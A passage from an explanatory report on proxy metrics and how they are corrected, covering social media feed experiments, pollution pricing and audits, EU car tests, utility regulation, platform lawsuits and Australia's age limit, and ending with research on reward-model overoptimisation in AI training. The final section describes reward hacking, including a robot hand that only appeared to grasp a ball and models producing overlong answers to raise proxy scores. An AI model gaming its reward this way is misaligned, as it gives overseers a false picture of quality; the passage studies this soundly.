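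Together, the alternative feeds reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own side and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can sometimes become better for society without becoming worse for business. The increase on X means that its ordinary feed was not maximising these users' desktop time. Companies may be less skilful at maximising engagement than their critics assume, or they may be pursuing another measure, such as whether users return months later.

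Users rated their experience slightly worse with the alternatives, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The designs that added news and challenged stereotypes caused most of the decline, perhaps because they showed posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. The design that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without measurably worsening users' experience. The alternatives did not measurably improve well-being, and even the one that added news did not improve users' knowledge of the news.

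William Brady and co-authors obtained a more favourable result on Bluesky, published in *Nature* in May 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to use one of three feeds they had built for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less prominence to people who post very often or are politically extreme. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a rise of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election.

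People using the engagement feed also came to believe that their network disliked the other party more. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, people using the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those using the engagement feed did.

This is evidence against the idea that people enjoy only the posts that provoke them, but it is weaker evidence about the cost to a large commercial platform. Bluesky carried no advertising at the time, so the experiment could not measure lost revenue. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the researchers' imitation of an engagement feed may have been less refined than the systems X and Meta have developed over many years.

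These experiments support a limited form of the divergence claim. Workable alternatives to engagement ranking exist, and some reduce hostility with little loss of use or enjoyment. But the gains are small, and no design improved every outcome measured. Companies can therefore choose how to rank posts, but they must decide which values to put first.

### Why the 2020 election experiments found no change in polarisation

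The best-known evidence against blaming feed ranking for polarisation comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. Related experiments removed reshared posts, showed people less from sources that shared their politics, or removed political advertisements. None measurably changed polarisation either.

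European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. A chronological feed is an obvious alternative to engagement ranking, but it is not necessarily calmer. In 2020 it showed people less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, reduced exposure to the most hostile political posts by 91% and changed little else. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says this difference helps to reconcile the results. He thinks changing the political balance of a feed often does little, whereas changing its level of animosity has a measurable effect.

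Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each tweet, when any effect would be strongest, while Guess and co-authors waited weeks or months. But the length of the experiments cannot be the whole explanation, because Stray and colleagues still found a small reduction in polarisation after several months. An effect that small is easy to miss, so a result indistinguishable from zero does not prove there was no effect.

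Turning a ranker off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, another team randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in some political opinions, and the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift back. One likely reason is that people keep following the accounts they started following while the ranker was on. The 2020 experiment only switched ranking off, for people who had used ranked feeds for years. However, neither switch changed affective polarisation on X, so this explanation fits opinions better than hostility.

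The experiments also differed in platform and period. X in 2024 was more political than Facebook or Instagram in 2020, and Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people who already saw a certain amount of politics. Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election. Critics of the Meta experiments pointed out that these measures may have made the ordinary feed less harmful than usual, which would have made any alternative look less beneficial.

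None of these experiments measured how publishers and politicians might change what they post if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, as some told Facebook they had done after 2018. This effect could be larger than the ones the experiments did measure. Stray and colleagues expect it to make their designs more effective, but it could also make them less effective, since people would learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewarded. For example, a hostile post that opens with a compassionate anecdote might score well with a model trained to detect compassion.

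### The collective trap

Continued use of a social media platform may not show that it benefits its users, because leaving a platform that all your friends use is different from living in a world where nobody uses it. Companies often point out that people keep coming back to their products, and when someone keeps using a product they could easily give up, it is usually reasonable to conclude that it benefits them.

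In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2023) compared how more than 1,000 American university students valued their TikTok or Instagram accounts when other people stayed on the platform and when other students left too. Students first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then considered a deactivation that would include the other participating students at their university, and said whether they would pay for it to happen or would need to be paid. Some answers had real consequences, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

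| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that users need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount that users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |

The two rows compare using the platform with different alternatives, so they are consistent. The average TikTok user would be $59 worse off if they alone left and $28 better off if everybody left. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $87 worse than nobody having it. Much of the $59 measures how unpleasant it is to miss out, which is a result of TikTok's own popularity. On average, students without an account would also have paid for others to leave, so the platforms harm people who do not use them.

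Researchers usually estimate what a free product is worth to its users by asking how much they would accept to give it up. By that method, TikTok is worth $59 a month to each student, but the second row suggests that it leaves them $28 worse off. Time spent has the same flaw as a measure of welfare, because people can prefer using a platform to being left out without being glad it exists. If a platform becomes more popular and being left out becomes more painful, both use and the payment needed to leave can rise while everyone becomes worse off.

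The averages don't show how much users disagreed. Nearly two-thirds of active TikTok users and about half of active Instagram users would have preferred a world without the platform, but many others valued it. The students were young Americans, and they were pricing a four-week break among fellow students, not the permanent end of a platform used by more than a billion people. Some may have expected everyone to move to another app, which would make leaving together seem like less of a loss than if every app disappeared.

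Such a trap weakens the argument that dissatisfied customers will leave and so force a company to improve. The average student in this experiment would put up with a decline in TikTok worth almost $59 over four weeks before quitting on their own. The experiment does not establish that engagement ranking creates the trap, however. Students could also feel left out of a chronological Instagram, and a better feed would not by itself remove the pressure on people who use it only because their friends do.

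## Evaluations of regulation, new metrics and liability

Dissatisfied users have little power to correct a platform by leaving if people use it mainly because their friends do, and people who live beside a polluting factory have even less power to correct the factory. In both cases, correction depends on governments, courts or the company itself. Governments have charged for the harm, changed who measures it, replaced the metric or limited who may use the product, and courts have awarded damages. Some of these remedies have existed long enough for researchers to compare behaviour with and without them.

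### Charging companies for pollution

A pollution tax leaves a company free to pursue profit but changes which choices are profitable. Fuel taxes do this for cars, although governments introduced most of them to raise money. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) used patent data and differences in fuel prices to test whether companies develop the car technologies that prices make more profitable. Acemoglu later used the same patent data.

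Fuel prices vary between countries, largely because taxes do, so a company that sells mainly to Italians has customers who pay more for fuel than one that sells mainly to Americans. Aghion and colleagues calculated an average fuel price for each company, giving more weight to countries where it had previously applied for more patents. They then compared changes in that price with changes in the company's patenting. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents on clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines.

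Companies also tended to keep inventing in fields they already knew, which slowed the shift. In simulations, fuel prices would have had to rise 40% above their 2005 level for the stock of clean patents to overtake the dirty stock within 15 years. Patents are a proxy, since a company can patent a battery and never sell it. The study therefore supports a hopeful form of the incentive claim, that research shifts when rewards change, but it does not measure any fall in pollution.

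Europe's carbon market provides evidence on pollution itself. Since 2005, EU power stations and large factories have had to hand over a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. A factory that emits less needs fewer permits and can sell any left over. The market covers only plants above certain sizes, so some companies in the same industry fall outside it. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matched French manufacturers inside the market with similar ones outside it and compared how the two groups changed after it opened.

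The market reduced the regulated manufacturers' emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable fall in their economic activity. Colmer and colleagues found no sign that the companies had moved polluting production to unregulated suppliers. The companies had invested in equipment that emitted less per unit of output. Using data from plants in four countries, Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) estimated a reduction of about 10% between 2005 and 2012, also without harm to the companies' performance.

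These results support the divergence claim for the period before 2005, since factories could evidently have polluted less without producing less. Colmer and colleagues studied only manufacturing, so the results are harder to extend to the power stations that caused most of the emissions in the market. The market opened 15 years after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, published its first assessment in 1990. Governments then issued so many permits that the price fell almost to zero in 2007.

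### Changing who pays the auditor

A charge for pollution works only if somebody measures the pollution honestly. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer. European car makers also chose and paid the laboratories that tested their cars.

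Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories and left about half of them under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

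Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

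The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, payment and supervision together, so it does not establish which change mattered most. It shows that a metric widely known to be unreliable could become reliable without new technology or changes to the pollution limits and fines. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015, two years after the results were published but 19 years after the court set up the system.

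### A market in factory dust

The same regulator later tried replacing its limit on the concentration of dust in a chimney's smoke with a permit market. The market caps the total amount of dust, which matters more for the harm to people nearby. It also makes factories pay for each extra kilogram, whereas under the old limit officials had few penalties apart from closing a factory, which they were reluctant to do.

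Suppose one factory can remove dust for 10 rupees a kilogram and another for 30. A rule that makes each remove 100 kilograms costs them 4,000 rupees in all. If the first factory removes all 200 kilograms and sells its spare permits to the second, the air is just as clean and the total cost is 2,000 rupees. The regulator does not need to know which factory has lower costs, because the permit price gives that factory a reason to remove more.

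*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a pollution market in Surat, India. The market opened in 2019, eight years after the environment ministry announced plans for pilot schemes. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of 317 factories to the market and left the rest under the old limit. All the factories had devices that measured dust continuously, so the devices alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

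Factories in the market emitted 20–30% less dust than the others. They held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of factories under the old rule met its limit. For a given amount of dust, trading reduced the cost of control by 11%, less than in the two-factory example because real factories' costs differed less. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the benefits, mostly longer lives, were worth at least 25 times the costs. That ratio depends on the value they put on a year of life, but only an extremely low value would make the costs exceed the benefits.

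The two Gujarat experiments are the strongest evidence in this field that a correction can work, because they assigned it to factories at random. They also support a weaker form of the persistence claim, since factories had been breaking the legal dust limit for decades in a state with a regulator and compulsory audits.

### Europe's new car tests

Europe replaced its laboratory test for cars in September 2017 for new models and a year later for all new cars. The new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), lasts 30 minutes instead of 20 and reaches higher speeds. It also accounts for optional equipment and closes many loopholes that let car makers prepare an unusually light, smooth-running car for the test.

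In a second new test, cars drive on public roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. The test limits nitrogen oxides and fine particles but not carbon dioxide, so official fuel ratings still come from the laboratory. In 2011, the European Commission's research centre published road measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limits allowed. The road test became compulsory for new models in 2017, two years after American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

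The new laboratory test narrowed the gap between cars' rated and actual fuel use but did not close it. The ICCT reported in 2024 that German drivers' cars used about 8% more fuel than their ratings in 2018 and about 14% more in 2022. It had earlier estimated the European gap under the old test at close to 40%. The Commission found larger gaps in the first data from the fuel meters that new cars must now carry, which it published in 2024. Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted about 24% more carbon dioxide than their ratings, and diesels about 18% more.

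Some of the gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road is unavoidable. Its rise since 2018 is more worrying, because it resembles the early years of the old test. The fuel meters are an improvement because they let regulators see the gap every year, whereas researchers had to infer the old one from fuel cards and drivers' websites. Regulators do not yet base fines on the new data.

Car makers also found a way to exploit the change of test. The EU planned to set its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from each maker's WLTP ratings in 2021, so a maker with higher ratings in 2021 would have easier targets later. In 2018 the Commission reported that makers were declaring WLTP emissions about 4.5% higher on average than their own tests had measured. Some now stood to gain from overstated ratings, after a decade in which makers had gained from ratings that were too low. Legislators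 based the starting point on measured emissions instead, before the higher declared figures could weaken the targets.

### Why plug-in hybrids reopened the gap

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from a socket and an engine that takes over when the battery is empty. Its official fuel rating therefore depends on how much of its driving is electric. Leaving aside some details, the rating is

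(1 − *u*) × fuel use with the engine running,

where *u* is the share of distance that regulators assume people drive on electricity. Take a car that uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres with the engine running. If *u* is 80%, its rating is 1.2 litres. If its owner really drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, it uses 4.2 litres, which is 3.5 times the rating.

Plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 had average official ratings of about 40 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre but emitted about 139, according to the European Commission's fuel-meter data. Studies of how drivers use these cars explain most of the difference. Official ratings assumed that drivers would cover 70–85% of their distance on electricity, but the ICCT and the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research found in 2022 that private owners managed 45–49% and drivers of company cars only 11–15%. An employee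 whose company pays for petrol, but not for electricity at home, has little reason to plug in.

Car makers could benefit without cheating, because each plug-in hybrid sold lowered a maker's average emissions rating and its risk of a fine, whether or not the buyer ever charged the battery. Plug-in hybrids rose from about 1% of new cars in the EU in 2019 to about 9% in 2021, as stricter carbon limits took effect, although purchase subsidies and tax breaks also encouraged buyers.

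The ICCT reported in 2020 that these cars used two to four times as much fuel as their ratings suggested. In 2023 the EU adopted lower assumptions about electric driving, which began to apply to new models in 2025, with a further reduction planned for 2027. At an assumed electric share of 50%, the car in the example would be rated at 3 litres. The correction took about five years from the first large study, and makers meanwhile sold millions of cars under the generous formula. A better test had stopped the old way of gaming, but makers' incentives had shifted to the assumed electric share, which the test did not check.

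### Targets for electricity networks

Performance-based regulation is meant to change what utilities are paid for. Joskow (2024), in *The Expansion of Incentive (Performance Based) Regulation of Electricity Distribution and Transmission*, traces its modern American form to the late 1980s, when some states began paying utilities to help customers save electricity. Utilities had been unenthusiastic because these savings reduced their sales. John Rowe, who ran a New England utility, argued to Joskow that "the rat needs to smell the cheese". By 2017, 25 states offered such incentives, and about 16 had targets for other results, such as shorter outages or fewer complaints.

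In many states the only consequence of missing a target is a bad public scorecard, but Massachusetts can penalize a utility up to 2.5% of its annual revenue from its wires. Profit is only a fraction of revenue, so in one case the maximum penalty would have taken more than a tenth of a utility's net income. Another Massachusetts utility had to pay $13.7 million, roughly a sixth of its expected profit, for missing some of its targets.

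Britain has the most influential scheme. Until 2015 it capped local electricity networks' charges for five years at a time and let the networks keep any savings. Joskow judges the results good, with lower costs, more investment and better service, though he says nobody knows how much of the improvement came from privatisation. The regulator, Ofgem, nevertheless began a review in 2008 because networks would have to connect wind farms, electric cars and heat pumps. The new scheme, RIIO ("revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs"), added environmental impact and social obligations to existing aims such as reliability, safety and customer satisfaction.

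RIIO also removed much of the reason to prefer buying equipment. Ofgem sets an allowance for a company's total spending, on both new equipment and running costs, and the company shares any saving with customers. In the earlier example, a company chose between a substation and payments to local businesses. If the substation this time costs £7 million a year and the payments cost £5 million a year, a company that has an allowance of £7 million and keeps half of any saving earns £1 million a year by choosing the payments. Under rate-of-return regulation, it earned nothing from them.

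The allowance was the weak part of the scheme because it relied heavily on the companies' own plans for the next eight years. Almost all of the local networks earned well above the expected return. Joskow thinks this was mainly because people bought fewer electric cars and heat pumps than planned, which left the networks with less work to do, and not because the networks were efficient. For example, a company with an allowance of £100 million to connect car chargers might spend only £60 million because few drivers wanted them. If it kept half the difference, it would earn £20 million without having become more efficient.

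Ofgem knew that network companies had a reason to forecast high costs if they expected to keep part of any underspending. It paid them for submitting accurate plans, but their returns were still excessive. From 2023 it shortened the period from eight years to five, tightened its demands for efficiency, rewrote the incentive for accurate plans and added automatic adjustments for demand. Ofgem had reported the high returns by 2019, so customers waited about four years for the correction. Experts had widely praised the eight-year period when it began because it encouraged long-term planning, but its length also delayed the correction.

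Service targets can also lead staff to manipulate the data. Southern California Edison earned rewards between 1997 and 2003 for keeping customers satisfied and workplace injuries low. Some employees kept dissatisfied customers out of the satisfaction survey by giving the surveyors false contact details, and managers discouraged staff from reporting injuries. In 2008 California's regulator ordered the company to return about $81 million and pay a $30 million fine. California no longer ties money to its service quality measures. Maine's regulator dropped a performance plan for Central Maine Power after 18 years because it was dissatisfied with the company's performance, then approved a new one in 2023.

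These cases show that performance-based regulation needs a regulator that can check forecasts and records for every target it adds. They do not show that it is worse than a guaranteed return on capital. Joskow observes that Ofgem now manages companies' decisions in much more detail than such schemes once required. Few American states could regulate in such detail. Hawaii has one of the most comprehensive plans, but its commission has a permanent staff of 68.

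### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and consider its reply. All of its findings on addictive design and harmful recommendations are still preliminary.

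The first came on 6 February 2026 and concerned TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects to infinite scroll (a feed with no end), videos that start by themselves, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use when assessing risks, such as how long children spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its reminders to take a break. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025,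 which would put the largest possible fine at about $11 billion.

On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It thinks Meta should switch off infinite scroll and autoplay by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). The article questions the legality of the Commission's approach. The investigation opened in May 2024, and Meta can now defend itself before any decision, according to PPC Land.

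The third finding, on 6 November, concerned TikTok's recommendations. The more someone watches one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok rejected the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that other large platforms with similar feeds have the same duties, so the case could affect them too.

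The Commission has closed some other cases. In December 2025, TikTok settled one about advertising transparency by accepting binding commitments, according to Slaughter and May. The Commission fined X €120 million the same month over its paid verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. These final decisions concern what platforms disclose and how they label accounts, and none requires a company to rank posts differently.

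In November 2023, Amnesty International published research showing that TikTok could draw children who watched videos about mental health toward depressive and suicidal content (Dittmer 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). The Commission opened its case in February 2024 (Schjødt, *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*), and three years after Amnesty's research it has still not reached a final decision. It is also unclear how much the proposed changes would help. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues changed the posts in people's feeds, but their experiments did not test a feed that ends.

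### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley. By her account, she had been hooked on social media since childhood, and this had made her mental health problems worse. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

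American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore argued that the companies had designed their products badly, with features such as infinite scroll and automatic play. The distinction between design and content matters for feeds, because an engagement ranker is part of a product's design but its effects depend on other people's posts. The companies objected repeatedly during the five-week trial that the questions were moving from design to content.

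In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". A verdict about one person cannot settle this, because a jury decides whether a product contributed to her illness, not how it affects teenagers on average.

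Six million dollars is too little to change either company's incentives by itself. Meta took in that much roughly every 12 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand awards of the same size would cost $6 billion. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case brought by the state, and Meta said it would appeal that as well. If appeal courts accept the argument about design, companies could also face liability for other products, including the AI chatbots now subject to lawsuits. If the courts reject it, these companies will have little legal reason to redesign their feeds.

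In September 2021, four and a half years before the verdict, leaked documents revealed Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls. The damages compensate Kaley for past harm and leave the companies to decide what to change.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia instead restricted who may hold an account. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law does not ban viewing, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*). Several American states have passed related laws, but courts have blocked most of them on free-speech grounds.

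The regulator's first evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
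| Agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Had used social media without the parent knowing (parents' survey) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth, so counting closed accounts would exaggerate the law's success. Children reported little change in well-being or offline activities, and they used messaging services and online games more often. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the law's effect from other changes over those months.

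*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and looked for a sudden change in social media use at the 16th birthday, since those just under and just over 16 are much alike except that the law covers only the younger group. It found no clear break, and more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because it was designed to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which is consistent with a small benefit.

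Weak enforcement is the most likely reason for the small change. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Few needed elaborate tricks to keep their accounts. A platform loses an active user whenever it removes a child, so it has little commercial reason to check carefully unless a fine is likely. In March 2026 eSafety said it had significant concerns about five platforms (*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*), and its investigations were continuing at the end of July (MLex, *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says*, 2026).

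The change in children's sense of missing out may matter more than the change in accounts. Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students would rather everybody left TikTok than leave alone, and a law can in principle achieve this collective exit when individuals cannot. Parents also reported less pressure to allow what other parents allow. Better enforcement could strengthen that effect but might still do little for mental health. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that earlier reviews found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. The law also does not change the feeds of anyone over 16.

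### What successful corrections shared

In the next table, the delay starts when public evidence of each problem first became widely available. These dates are partly a matter of judgement, and some people inside the companies or regulators knew of the problems earlier.

| Problem | Public evidence | Remedy in force | Delay | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from European factories | 1990 | 2005 | 15 years | Emissions 14–16% lower at French manufacturers |
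| False pollution audits in Gujarat | 2013 | 2015 | 2 years | 80% fewer false reports in the experiment |
| Misleading European fuel ratings | 2013 | 2017 | 4 years | Gap much smaller, but growing again |
| Misleading ratings for plug-in hybrids | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | No full evaluation yet |
| Excess returns for British networks | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years | No full evaluation yet |
| Harmful recommendations on TikTok | 2023 | None | 3 years and continuing | Preliminary findings only |
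| Children's use of social media in Australia | 2021 | 2025 | 4 years | Use down from 86% to 82% |

The remedies that clearly reduced harm removed control of the measurement from the company that stood to gain from it. Gujarat's new auditors no longer depended on the factories for work, and instruments in Surat recorded dust all day. Where companies kept control of an important figure, problems tended to return, as they did with British networks' spending plans and the emissions that car makers declared in 2018. Australia also left age checks to the platforms, which had a reason not to find children.

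Success also depended on charging for something close to the harm, because this leaves fewer ways to improve the measure without reducing the harm. A factory in Surat could lower its bill only by emitting less dust or by paying another factory to do so, whereas a plug-in hybrid's rating depended on a guess about its owner's habits.

Several reforms worked only because somebody kept checking afterwards. Fuel meters revealed the problem with plug-in hybrids, and Ofgem's reviews revealed the excess returns. A single change of metric would have failed in both cases, much as Hanoi's switch to rats' tails did. Regulators limited the damage when they could revise a rule quickly. Legislators stopped car makers from inflating the 2021 starting point, but they took five years to correct the hybrid formula.

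Social media regulators lack some of these advantages. No instrument measures how well informed the public is, or a teenager's well-being, as directly as one can measure the dust from a chimney, and the company that runs a feed holds the best data on how people use it. The Digital Services Act tries to make up for this by requiring companies to assess their own risks and giving the Commission access to internal documents. This lets a company give the first account of its own conduct, as the old audits in Gujarat did, and the Commission has yet to show that it can correct a bad assessment promptly.

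## Experiments on AI systems trained on a proxy

Researchers can train an AI system on a proxy and measure the effect on the true goal, whereas studies of social media can only estimate that effect. In most of these experiments, however, the "true" goal is itself a simplification.

### How human ratings become a training target

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so AI developers ask people to compare answers. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many thousands of comparisons, the developer trains a reward model to give every answer a score that fits the raters' choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

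1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that A is chosen over B is 50%. It is 73% if A scores one point more than B, and 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The developer can then score any number of new answers without asking anyone to rate them. In a method called best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the developer's software keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot so that it is more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones.

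The reward model may predict the raters' choices badly, and the raters may also choose an answer that only looks good. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

### The rise and fall of true quality

The best-known measurements of the first kind of error come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, they replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against each small one and tracked the gold score throughout.

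The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the score from the small model kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*).

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the language model would ordinarily give. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical distance. *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* determines how soon improvement turns into decline. The table shows the curve for the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

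| Answers to choose from | 1 | 10 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

In this experiment, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 60,000 gave worse results than choosing from ten, though still better results than not choosing at all. Reinforcement learning also improved the answers at first and then made them worse, but both effects took larger changes to the model.

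Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original version, a common precaution. This worked no better than stopping training early, although they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

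Independent errors that follow a bell curve reduce an improvement but don't reverse it, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping readers. OpenAI had seen optimised models write very long answers where people wanted short ones.

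Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This seems to contradict Maier and colleagues, who argue that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance. But Gao and colleagues could check the gold score at every step, whereas a developer who doesn't measure the true goal has no such results to extrapolate from.

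### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. Quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4, followed nearly the same curve as in reinforcement learning, and correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem. The comparisons are a limited sample of what people want, with or without a reward model.

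Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of *K* and log *M*),

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows and *M* is the number of comparisons. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and risks a decline. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in results.

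Developers can use the rule to decide when to stop, but it also implies that the achievable improvement grows slowly with extra data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable improvement by about 41%.

Developers can also combine several reward models or mark down answers whose scores are uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that both methods reduce overoptimisation. Another defence is to collect fresh comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns about the kinds of answers the chatbot now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should delay the decline but would not remove the dilution caused by random errors.

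In this research, overoptimisation looks manageable where reliable ratings are available. But all three studies used a language model in place of human judgement, so they could not detect the second kind of error, in which people themselves approve of answers that serve them badly.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

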